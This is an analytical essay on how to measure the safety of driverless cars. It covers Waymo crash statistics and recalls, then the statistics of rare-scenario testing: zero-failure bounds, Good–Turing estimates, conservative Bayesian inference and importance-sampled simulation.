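The human crash rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo adds an estimate of the injury crashes that drivers never report, which raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but the size of the gap shows how much a human crash rate depends on where people drive. The rate may depend at least as much on the driving situation, which neither comparison adjusts for.

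Injury rates also make robotaxis look slightly safer than they are, because the cars often drive empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the institute's study, nobody was in the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less than humans doesn't make a system "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### How an average hides a weak spot

Suppose a driving system crashes at 0.3 times the human rate in 99.9% of its driving and at 10 times the human rate in the other 0.1%. If human drivers crash equally often per mile in both, the overall ratio is

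$$0.999 \times 0.3 + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.31$$

At the rate that Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have about 203 crashes over 50 million miles, compared with 61 for the system. If the system crashed at 10 times the human rate in 0.1% of those miles, its count would rise to 63, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about 8. Even if it crashed at 100 times the human rate in those miles, its overall crash rate would be 0.40 times the human rate, which is still within the study's confidence interval.

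A weak spot is easier to detect if humans also crash often there. If their crash rate per mile were ten times higher in the 0.1% of miles, the system's overall ratio would be 0.40 instead of 0.31. How much a weak spot raises the ratio depends on the situation's share of human crashes rather than its share of miles. Weak spots are therefore hardest to see in an average when they occur in situations that human drivers handle without trouble, such as a closed ramp with a sign in front of it.

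Breaking crashes down by situation is useful only with the mileage driven in each situation. Of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If Waymo and human drivers did the same share of their driving in the dark, Waymo's crash rate would be 0.48 times the human rate in the dark and 0.26 times in the light. But robotaxis may do a larger share of their driving at night. If humans drove 20% of their miles in the dark and Waymo 40%, the ratios would be 0.24 in the dark and 0.35 in the light, and Waymo would compare better in the dark. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by lighting and rightly drew no conclusion from the difference. Waymo can't adjust the figures on its page for time of day either, because the human mileage data comes only as annual averages.

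Every police report records darkness, which is a common condition, but nobody publishes mileage for rare situations such as streets with a burning vehicle. Waymo's page sorts crashes by how the vehicles collided, not by the situation on the road. It lists 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an estimated 169. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes because the other driver usually causes them. Among the two-vehicle crashes in the institute's study, Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead in 2 and were hit from behind in 13.

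Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. The best evidence of such behaviour comes from safety investigations and recalls. Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls involve changing their software or restricting where they drive, rather than having the cars returned.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

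Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars detected the buses and stopped or began to stop. But the system also had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

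If this account is right, the system identified the scene correctly but a second goal then overrode the right response, so the failure was not simply a model treating a rare scene as a common one. The features that protect priority vehicles already existed and had not caused this problem before, so the change in prediction seems to have triggered it. A new release can evidently break behaviour that worked in the previous one, and miles driven with the old software are weak evidence about the new one in the scenes that the change affects.

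Waymo finished updating the cars on November 17. It said it believed the fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By December 1, the company had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, a school district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. That total includes citations from before the update, so it doesn't by itself show that the fix failed. The violations in January are clearer evidence that it did. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district's count had reached 24 by the middle of that month.

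The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these January cases. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

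The immediate error was therefore human, though a person is a useful backup only if they answer correctly. The case also doesn't show whether the November update worked, because that update corrected a different fault. The difference matters less to the safety of a child crossing the road. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the issue, and the January violations support his view.

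Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Investigators looked at this scene because a Waymo car had passed the bus, so it doesn't show whether human drivers do any better. Comparing the two would require a count of all stopped buses that Waymo cars and human drivers meet on the same streets. Buses with cameras on their stop arms, like this one, could provide that count. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often humans pass school buses, but the recall report gives no figures.

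### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt.

This looks more like the drift toward typical driving that theory predicts. Drivers on a wet road usually slow down and continue, but they should stop for deep water. Slowing down could also be an average of stopping and driving on, as in the ladder example. But a hand-written rule to reduce speed in standing water would produce the same behaviour, and the recall report doesn't identify which part of the system made the decision. The report does make it unlikely that the system failed to detect the water. Training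 on more pictures of floods may not have helped if the fault was in how the system weighed the risk of continuing.

The recall covers 3,791 vehicles across the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. On the day of the incident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not improve how the cars respond to water, so a car could still encounter a sudden flood outside the restricted areas. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

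### Closed ramps and construction zones

Freeway construction zones are a better test of whether a fix for one version of a situation works in another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

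On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for active construction. Waymo says the system may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

The April measures evidently did not cover the situation in May. Both cases involved freeway construction, but the system has to notice different things when a sign marks a closed ramp than when cones line an open lane. The same problem appeared when Liu and colleagues added Waymo's intersection scenes to their training data and the policy got worse at intersections of another kind. A developer who records "construction zones" as one solved category may be overlooking differences like these.

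Cars that share the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas a human driver may correctly read a row of cones that the previous driver misread. Seven events in a day may therefore amount to one or two independent failures. The confidence intervals for crash rates assume that crashes happen independently. That is probably close enough to true for ordinary collisions, but a single unusual road layout could produce many failures in one night.

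Waymo's June software update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority and make cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the update on June 29. The amended recall report is dated July 2, which is too soon to show whether the remedy worked.

None of this affects the favourable crash rates. The institute's study ends in 2024 and leaves out freeways. Waymo's page compares only crashes on surface streets, and its five areas do not include San Antonio, where the flood happened.

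### Emergency scenes

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent a letter to developers of driverless systems about what it called a clear pattern of interference with first responders. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He described the inability to handle them as a functional insufficiency, meaning the system lacks an ability it needs even when nothing has broken.

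The letter does not name any company or give the number of incidents. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the letter followed several high-profile incidents involving Waymo cars, and that it is unclear how the agency would penalise a company whose cars obstruct responders. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has also started work on performance standards for automated vehicles.

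A scene can be rare per mile and still be routine for a fleet, so Morrison's statement can be consistent with the driving logs, in which unusual scenes of every kind made up about 0.03% of the miles. If a car met an active emergency scene once in 100,000 miles, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would have included about 2,700 of them. A developer can be nearly certain that its cars will encounter such scenes, and a city's fire crews will meet the cars repeatedly. Regulators therefore have good reason to reject rarity as an excuse.

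These scenes may not be rare in the training data. A fleet that has met thousands of them should have thousands of recordings, which would make a simple shortage of footage a less likely explanation. However, a driverless car's recording of a fire shows only what the car did. For imitation learning, developers would also need examples of what a good human driver would do, which they would have to get from supervised cars, simulation or people who label the right response afterwards.

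The letter is the closest official evidence on the burning-vehicle case, and it shows that cars have failed to respond to smoke and fire on real roads. It doesn't specify whether the cars failed to detect the fire, detected it and drove on, or stopped in the way. Stopping in the way of a fire engine is a serious error, but a different one from driving on as if nothing were unusual.

### From incidents to causes

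Calculating a failure rate from the 24 school-bus violations requires knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in Austin. The rate would be 1% if they met 2,400 and 0.01% if they met 240,000. Waymo could presumably estimate the number from its logs, since its cars identify the buses. Emergency scenes and construction zones would need the same kind of count, along with the rate at which human drivers fail in the same scenes. Police records can't provide that rate because they usually don't include drivers who pass a closure sign and turn back unharmed.

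Even a complete set of rates would not show that the failures happened because the situations were rare in training. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in all three recall reports. Waymo's statements elsewhere in the reports point to conflicting priorities at least as often as to a failure to recognise the scene. Priorities can be wrong because the model was trained on too few examples of a situation or because an engineer set them badly.

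The school-bus fault could help answer this question because it has a known starting date. Waymo could run the software from before and after the August release on the same recorded bus encounters, then check whether the number of bus scenes in the training data had changed between versions. If it hadn't, rarity alone could not explain why the newer version drove on.

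## How much driving would demonstrate safety in rare scenarios

Suppose Waymo changes its software again and its cars then stop correctly for 1,000 school buses in a row. That would be almost impossible if the true failure rate were 1 in 100. But if the rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have a 37% chance of happening, so 1,000 correct stops can't rule that rate out.

### The zero-failure bound

If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

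$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For the school buses, the limit is 3 in 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

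"95% confidence" means that a car with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the car's failure rate is below the limit.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same test would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

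The 275 million miles are a minimum, and even a car safer than human drivers could easily have a fatal crash before completing them. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive over 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that it is safer. Even that figure assumes that the human rate is known exactly and stays constant, although it fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

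Existing fleets could not cover such distances in 2016. Waymo's cars alone had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, though their software changed during that time.

ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, uses the same formula in an example about automatic emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system fails the test if a failure occurs before the required distance is complete. The developer can't keep driving until the results improve, because extra chances to pass would let through more unsafe systems. Allowing for one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and the developer has to decide to do so before the test starts.

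### One rare scenario

The bound works for encounters as well as miles. Suppose a car meets an active emergency scene once per 100,000 miles, and a regulator wants to know that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. This takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 300 million miles. In general, with $e$ encounters per mile and an allowed failure probability $q$,

$$\text{miles needed} \approx \frac{3}{e\,q}$$

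If cars met burning vehicles once per 10 million miles, the same standard would take 30 billion miles.

The allowed probability of a failure should depend on its consequences. ISO 21448 lets developers divide the acceptable rate of harm by the probability that a failure causes harm to get the acceptable failure rate. If one failure in 50 hurt somebody, a developer could demonstrate the same rate of harm with a fiftieth of the driving, or 6 million miles instead of 300 million, but would also need evidence that no more than one failure in 50 causes harm.

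Exposure and failure probability can also be estimated from separate data, with human-driven cars supplying the encounter rate and staged encounters on a test track supplying the failure probability. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the chances of error add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence give a combined result at 95%. Meeting the higher confidence level raises the number of clean encounters needed from 3,000 to about 3,700. However, a driving system partly determines its own exposure. A car that follows others closely, for instance, will meet more emergencies that call for hard braking than the human drivers' records suggest.

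### Many scenarios at once

Suppose there are 100 such scenarios, each occurring once per 100,000 miles, and the car must meet the standard of 1 in 1,000 in every one. The same 300 million miles still provide about 3,000 encounters with each scenario, but the car now has to get through all 100 tests without a single failure. If it fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters, ten times better than required, it has a 74% chance of passing any one test and practically no chance of passing them all. Even if it fails in only 1 of 100,000, its chance of passing them all is about 5%.

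A car that failed in exactly 1 of 1,000 encounters in every scenario would pass about five of the 100 tests by chance. To keep the chance of one or more such passes to 5%, the developer would need about 7,600 encounters per scenario without a failure, or 760 million miles.

The burden is much lighter if only the total risk matters. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the probability of failure in a randomly selected scenario as

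$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, Op_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the failure probability in scenario type $i$ and $Op_i$ is that type's share of what the car meets on the road. Showing that the average over the 100 scenarios is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters in total, which the car would have after 3 million miles. That is only about 30 encounters with each scenario, however, so the failure rate in any one of them could still be as high as 10%. A regulator worried about school buses would hardly accept that.

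### Scenarios nobody has recorded

A list of 100 scenarios leaves out everything that no one has thought of or seen. The Good–Turing estimate, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, gives the total probability of such cases. Suppose a developer has logged 50,000 unusual events and sorted them by type, and 400 of them are the only one of their type. In the form given in *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015), the chance that the next event is of a new type is

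$$\hat P_0 = \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{400}{50{,}000} = 0.8\%$$

where $N_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of events. To see why, take one event out of the log at random and pretend that it hasn't happened yet. It would be new compared with the other 49,999 only if it is one of the 400.

A similar formula estimates the total probability of types seen $i$ times as about $(i+1)N_{i+1}/n$. If 150 types appear exactly twice, the next event has a 0.6% chance of being of a type seen once so far. About 1.4% of future unusual events would then be of types for which the developer has at most one recording. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) generalises the idea to any threshold, to measure how often a deployed model will face situations for which there is too little data.

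If a car has one unusual event every 3,000 miles, roughly the frequency in Waymo's logs, and each event has a 0.8% chance of being a new type, the car will meet a new type every 375,000 miles. If it failed in a tenth of these, it would fail on a new type once every 3.75 million miles, however well it handled the known ones. The tenth is a guess, since the Good–Turing estimate covers only how often new types turn up, not how the car handles them.

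The estimate also depends heavily on how the developer sorts events into types. If all vehicle fires count as one type, few types will appear only once. If the developer sorts fires by vehicle, colour and weather, nearly every event will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. Ideally, each type would contain scenes that the policy handles alike, but developers may learn that two scenes belong to different types only when a fix for one doesn't work for the other. For example, Waymo's measures for closed ramps evidently did not cover lanes closed with cones.

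### Heavy-tailed surprises

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that developers may be unable to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing the failures that occur, because a heavy tail of rare surprises could keep causing new failures indefinitely. He imagines two worlds that both have one unsafe surprise per million miles, with 100 kinds of surprise in one world and 100,000 in the other.

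A developer could use the test log to tell these worlds apart. After a billion miles, each world's log would contain about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds, almost certainly no kind would have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises would be the only one of their kind in the log, so the estimate would be 99%.

It is an open question which world is closer to real driving. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. Other software has long tails of faults. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM systems, in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing one of them does very little for reliability.

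I think the argument turns on how far a fix carries over.

Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise. If the 100,000 kinds instead fell into 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one kind fixed its whole family, a billion miles of testing would remove about 63% of the surprises instead of 1%. The evidence on whether learning carries over between related situations is mixed. Training on strong storms from one ocean helped weather models in another, but training on strong storms of a different type didn't help.

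A heavy tail of rare situations makes a car hard to improve, but it doesn't make the car's overall failure rate harder to measure. A long test drive includes rare situations of every kind in proportion to their frequency, so the zero-failure bound covers even the kinds that nobody has listed. This holds only if the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later.

### Updates, new cities and repeated trials

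The bound assumes that the failure probability stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that the test miles used to support a reliability claim all come from the same version. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks. Each version then covers 30 million miles. If nobody dies, those miles show only that the version's death rate is below 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

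Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against basing safety claims on a long record of improvement, because an update can make a system worse even when the overall trend is good. After a bad update, a forecast based on the trend stays favourable until the next failure. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over from the system, and found the models potentially valuable for planning tests. But disengagements also depend on the driver, who may trust a better system more and step in less readily when it goes wrong.

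Moving a car to a new city can change its failure rate per mile even if the software stays the same. Suppose a car fails on 1 in 100 flooded roads. It would have one such failure per billion miles in a city where it meets a flooded road every 10 million miles, but one per 10 million miles in a city where it meets a flooded road every 100,000 miles.

The bound also requires independent trials. If a fleet's 3,000 encounters with construction zones come from 30 passes through each of 100 sites, and the cars always do the same thing at the same site, there are only 100 independent trials. The upper limit is then 3% instead of 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this kind of dependence by letting a run's probability of failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

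Incomplete records may also lead an assessor to a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even one who tries to use them cautiously, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log might contain four errors in 50,000 decisions without recording whether the monitor intervened needlessly or missed a danger.

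### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others have since applied to self-driving cars, combines mileage with evidence gathered before road testing. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior distribution that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. With few or no failures in the data, the result depends strongly on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

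In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal $\epsilon$, plus a floor below which no car's failure rate could be. The method then finds the prior distribution that fits these statements and gives the least confidence in the claim that the rate is below $p$. After $n$ miles without a failure, this worst case puts probability $\theta$ on the goal itself and the rest just above $p$, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect. The odds that the claim is true are then about

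$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times e^{(p-\epsilon)n}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the human death rate and the goal to a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, means multiplying those odds by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million miles, and one who starts out 50% sure needs 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

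The reduction in miles is similar for a rare scenario. If the assessor is already 90% sure that a car fails in at most 1 of 10,000 emergency scenes, about 830 encounters without a failure are enough to support the claim that it fails in at most 1 of 1,000. The car then needs to drive 83 million miles instead of 300 million.

One death raises the required driving from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst-case prior then assigns the 90% probability to cars so safe that they would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not one of them. Even without a death, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

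Zhao and colleagues extend the method to software updates and new cities by adding a probability that the new version, or the car in the new city, is no worse than before. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence in the update, the new version surprisingly needs more driving than the old one did, because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version met a very strict goal but has only the weaker comparison for the new one. Waymo's school-bus problem, which began with a software release, suggests that 99% confidence in an update would itself need good evidence.

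The main objection is that most of the final confidence comes from the prior. In the favourable example, 69 million miles of driving raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and the initial 90% has to be justified by other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, on the track record of similar systems and on simulation. An end-to-end policy without such a subsystem provides little evidence for a prior. Even with one, a check that covers only collisions and traffic law gives no reason for confidence about how the policy handles burning vehicles. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable priors for self-driving cars remains an open problem.

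*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper limits can also mislead when people use them in later decisions, and recommends stating all the available information candidly. Zhao and colleagues found a related problem in their own method. The worst-case prior for one question, such as whether the death rate is below a limit, gives overly optimistic answers to another, such as what death rate to expect.

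A developer can start with less evidence by releasing cars in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe one such method, called confidence bootstrapping, by Bishop and colleagues. At each stage, the assessor calculates a conservative lower limit on the chance of completing a set amount of further driving without a failure. Each stage completed without a failure supports a larger next stage. This keeps the risk small while there is little evidence, but confidence in the first stage still has to come almost entirely from the prior.

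## Simulation and accelerated testing of rare scenarios

Simulated miles are cheap, but in a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic, failures are as rare as on the road. Suppose an end-to-end policy crashes on one in a million simulated trips. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that estimating a crash probability $p$ with a relative error of $\epsilon$ takes about

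$$N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

trips. For an error of 10%, that is 100 million trips. They would include about 100 crashes, and chance typically moves a count of 100 by about 10.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets those 100 crashes from far fewer trips. The tester makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator, records how much more common they are, and scales the result back down. In the form that Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) use in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, the estimate from $n$ trips is

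$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{crash} \mid x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ describes what happens on trip $i$, such as the movements of other cars. Its probability is $P(x_i)$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the altered traffic. The ratio $P(x_i)/q(x_i)$ is the trip's weight.

If the altered traffic raises the crash probability from one in a million to 1%, and every crash has the same weight, that weight is 1/10,000. A test of 10,000 trips then produces about 100 crashes. Multiplying 100 by the weight and dividing by 10,000 trips gives one in a million, with the same 10% error as 100 million trips in unaltered traffic.

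Badly chosen weights can make the estimate badly wrong without warning. Suppose half of the policy's crashes involve a car cutting in and half involve a stalled car behind a bend. The tester makes cut-ins so common that they cause a crash on 1% of trips, but accidentally makes stalled cars rarer, so that they cause a crash on only one trip in 10 million. A test of 10,000 trips has a 99.9% chance of including no stalled-car crash. In that case, the tester sees about 100 cut-in crashes and reports a rate of one in 2 million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%. In the other 0.1% of tests, a single stalled-car crash with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 500 times the true rate.

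The average over many such tests is still correct, but a single test may be inaccurate. If the altered traffic leaves out stalled cars completely, even the average is wrong. Feng and colleagues state that avoiding this requires $q(x)$ to be above zero for every $x$ that can occur in ordinary traffic and lead to a crash.

Long trips cause another problem, because a trip's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision by every other car. Suppose each ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1. Eight cars deciding ten times a second make 1,000 decisions in 12.5 seconds. By then, weights typically vary by a factor of about 24 in either direction, and a few trips with huge weights determine the result.

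### Two accelerated tests

O'Kelly and colleagues tested an end-to-end policy on a simulated 2 km stretch of highway in California. The policy received rendered camera images and lidar readings. Five other cars were controlled by models that imitated drivers in recorded highway traffic. A search procedure repeatedly selected the most dangerous simulations and made the traffic more like theirs, until the other cars were boxing in the tested car and those behind it were driving 20% faster.

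The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. This is a modest gain, partly because the researchers wanted to keep the weights stable and so limited how far the search could change the traffic.

O'Kelly and colleagues report eight comparisons between reweighted estimates and plain simulation, covering two policies and different definitions of a dangerous event. The reweighted estimate is lower in seven. In one, it is 19 per 100,000 trips, while plain simulation gives 43, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The comparisons overlap, so the pattern may be chance, but it would also appear if the altered traffic rarely produced some kinds of danger. They checked their estimates only against plain simulation, so the results don't show how often the policies would crash on a real highway.

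Feng and colleagues reduced the number of trips much further by changing less of the traffic. They trained a neural network to decide when one nearby car should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. All other cars behave as in recorded traffic, so their decisions have a ratio of exactly 1 and don't make the weights more variable. Their training method, dense reinforcement learning, removes every moment without a crash risk, which was about 99.8% of the time steps in their two-lane highway test.

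On that highway, estimating a simulated car's crash rate took about 91,000 trips of 400 m instead of 190 million, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in these trips as in ordinary simulated traffic, but unequal weights made the estimate less precise. With equal weights, about 9,300 trips would have given the same precision.

The weights can also go wrong in practice. In one variant, the network learned from traffic it generated itself. The finished test underestimated the crash rate, even though crashes had become more frequent during training, which looked like progress. Feng and colleagues could detect this only because they had also run a plain simulation with hundreds of millions of trips. A developer who uses importance sampling to avoid that simulation would have no such result to compare against.

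Feng and colleagues then put a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Reaching the required precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million each in ordinary virtual traffic. The car's motion was real, but it never had to detect a physical vehicle. They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match those from ordinary simulated traffic, which they built from recordings of human driving. Whether the estimates also match crash rates on public roads depends on how accurately that traffic represents rare behaviour.

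### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Many simulation tests look for failures without estimating how common they are. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, uses reinforcement learning to search for a likely sequence of events that ends in a crash. The search is rewarded for causing a crash and penalized for each improbable event. Without such a penalty, it may find crashes that would almost never happen. When Feng and colleagues trained eight cars only to make the tested car crash, in one case three cars cooperated to encircle it.

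*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a similar balance between danger and plausibility. Its ideal attacker chooses a path $Y$ for another car with probability

$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(Y)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

where $P_{\text{prior}}(Y)$ is the path's probability in normal traffic, $J(Y)$ is the reward that the driving policy earns when it meets that path, and $\tau$ is an adjustable setting. Suppose a normal merge has a probability of 99% and gives the policy a reward of 10, while a violent cut-in has a probability of 1% and gives it 0. The attacker chooses the cut-in 3% of the time if $\tau$ is 10, 60% of the time if $\tau$ is 2, and over 99% of the time if $\tau$ is 1.

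The number of crashes in such a test therefore depends on $\tau$ as well as on the policy, and it can't be used to estimate a crash rate unless the tester also keeps the weights. O'Kelly and colleagues make the same objection to searches for any crash, which don't show how likely each crash is. Such a search could find a thousand versions of one event that a fleet would meet once a century.

The search is still very useful because an engineer can fix a fault after seeing it once. But a search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the zero-failure bound doesn't apply to trials that an attacker chose. The attacker may also be out of date. The 2026 paper argues that a policy's weak spots change as it learns, so a fixed attacker gradually stops finding them. The paper's method retrains the attacker along with the policy, which should help training, but a final test would need an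 attacker that the policy hasn't already trained against.

### Scenario catalogues and track tests

A scenario catalogue is a list of situations with adjustable parameters. For a cut-in, these might be the tested car's speed, the other car's speed and the gap between them. A developer can divide each parameter's range into ten intervals and run one test for each of the 1,000 combinations. "Full coverage" of the scenario then means every combination has at least one test.

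This doesn't show that the policy is safe throughout each range. Suppose it fails in a region that spans 5% of each of the three ranges. That region makes up 0.0125% of possible cut-ins, and 1,000 randomly placed tests would miss it about 88% of the time. Finer intervals help, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with more intervals or more parameters. Ten parameters with ten intervals each would require 10 billion tests.

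An end-to-end policy makes this worse because its input is an image. A planner that receives only positions and speeds will treat a red van and a blue van identically if their positions and speeds match, but an end-to-end policy may not. Paint, lighting and shadows on the road are therefore parameters too, and a catalogue can't list them all. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the number of possible configurations "casts serious doubt on any claims of coverage."

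Coverage figures also don't account for situations missing from the catalogue. Feng and colleagues mention a standard model that sorts scenario parameters into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Their tests cover mainly road geometry and moving objects. Tests could fully cover a catalogue limited to those two layers without including a burning vehicle or a lane closed with cones. Developers may soon need to report coverage despite this limitation. According to Foretellix's *NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Super Raises the Bar for Autonomous Driving*, a UN regulation will require manufacturers to demonstrate coverage of the operational design domain from January 2027. Foretellix sells validation software, so it has an interest in this requirement.

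Coverage weights every combination equally, however often drivers meet it. Turning catalogue results into a failure rate requires knowing how often each situation occurs, which nobody has measured for most rare situations.

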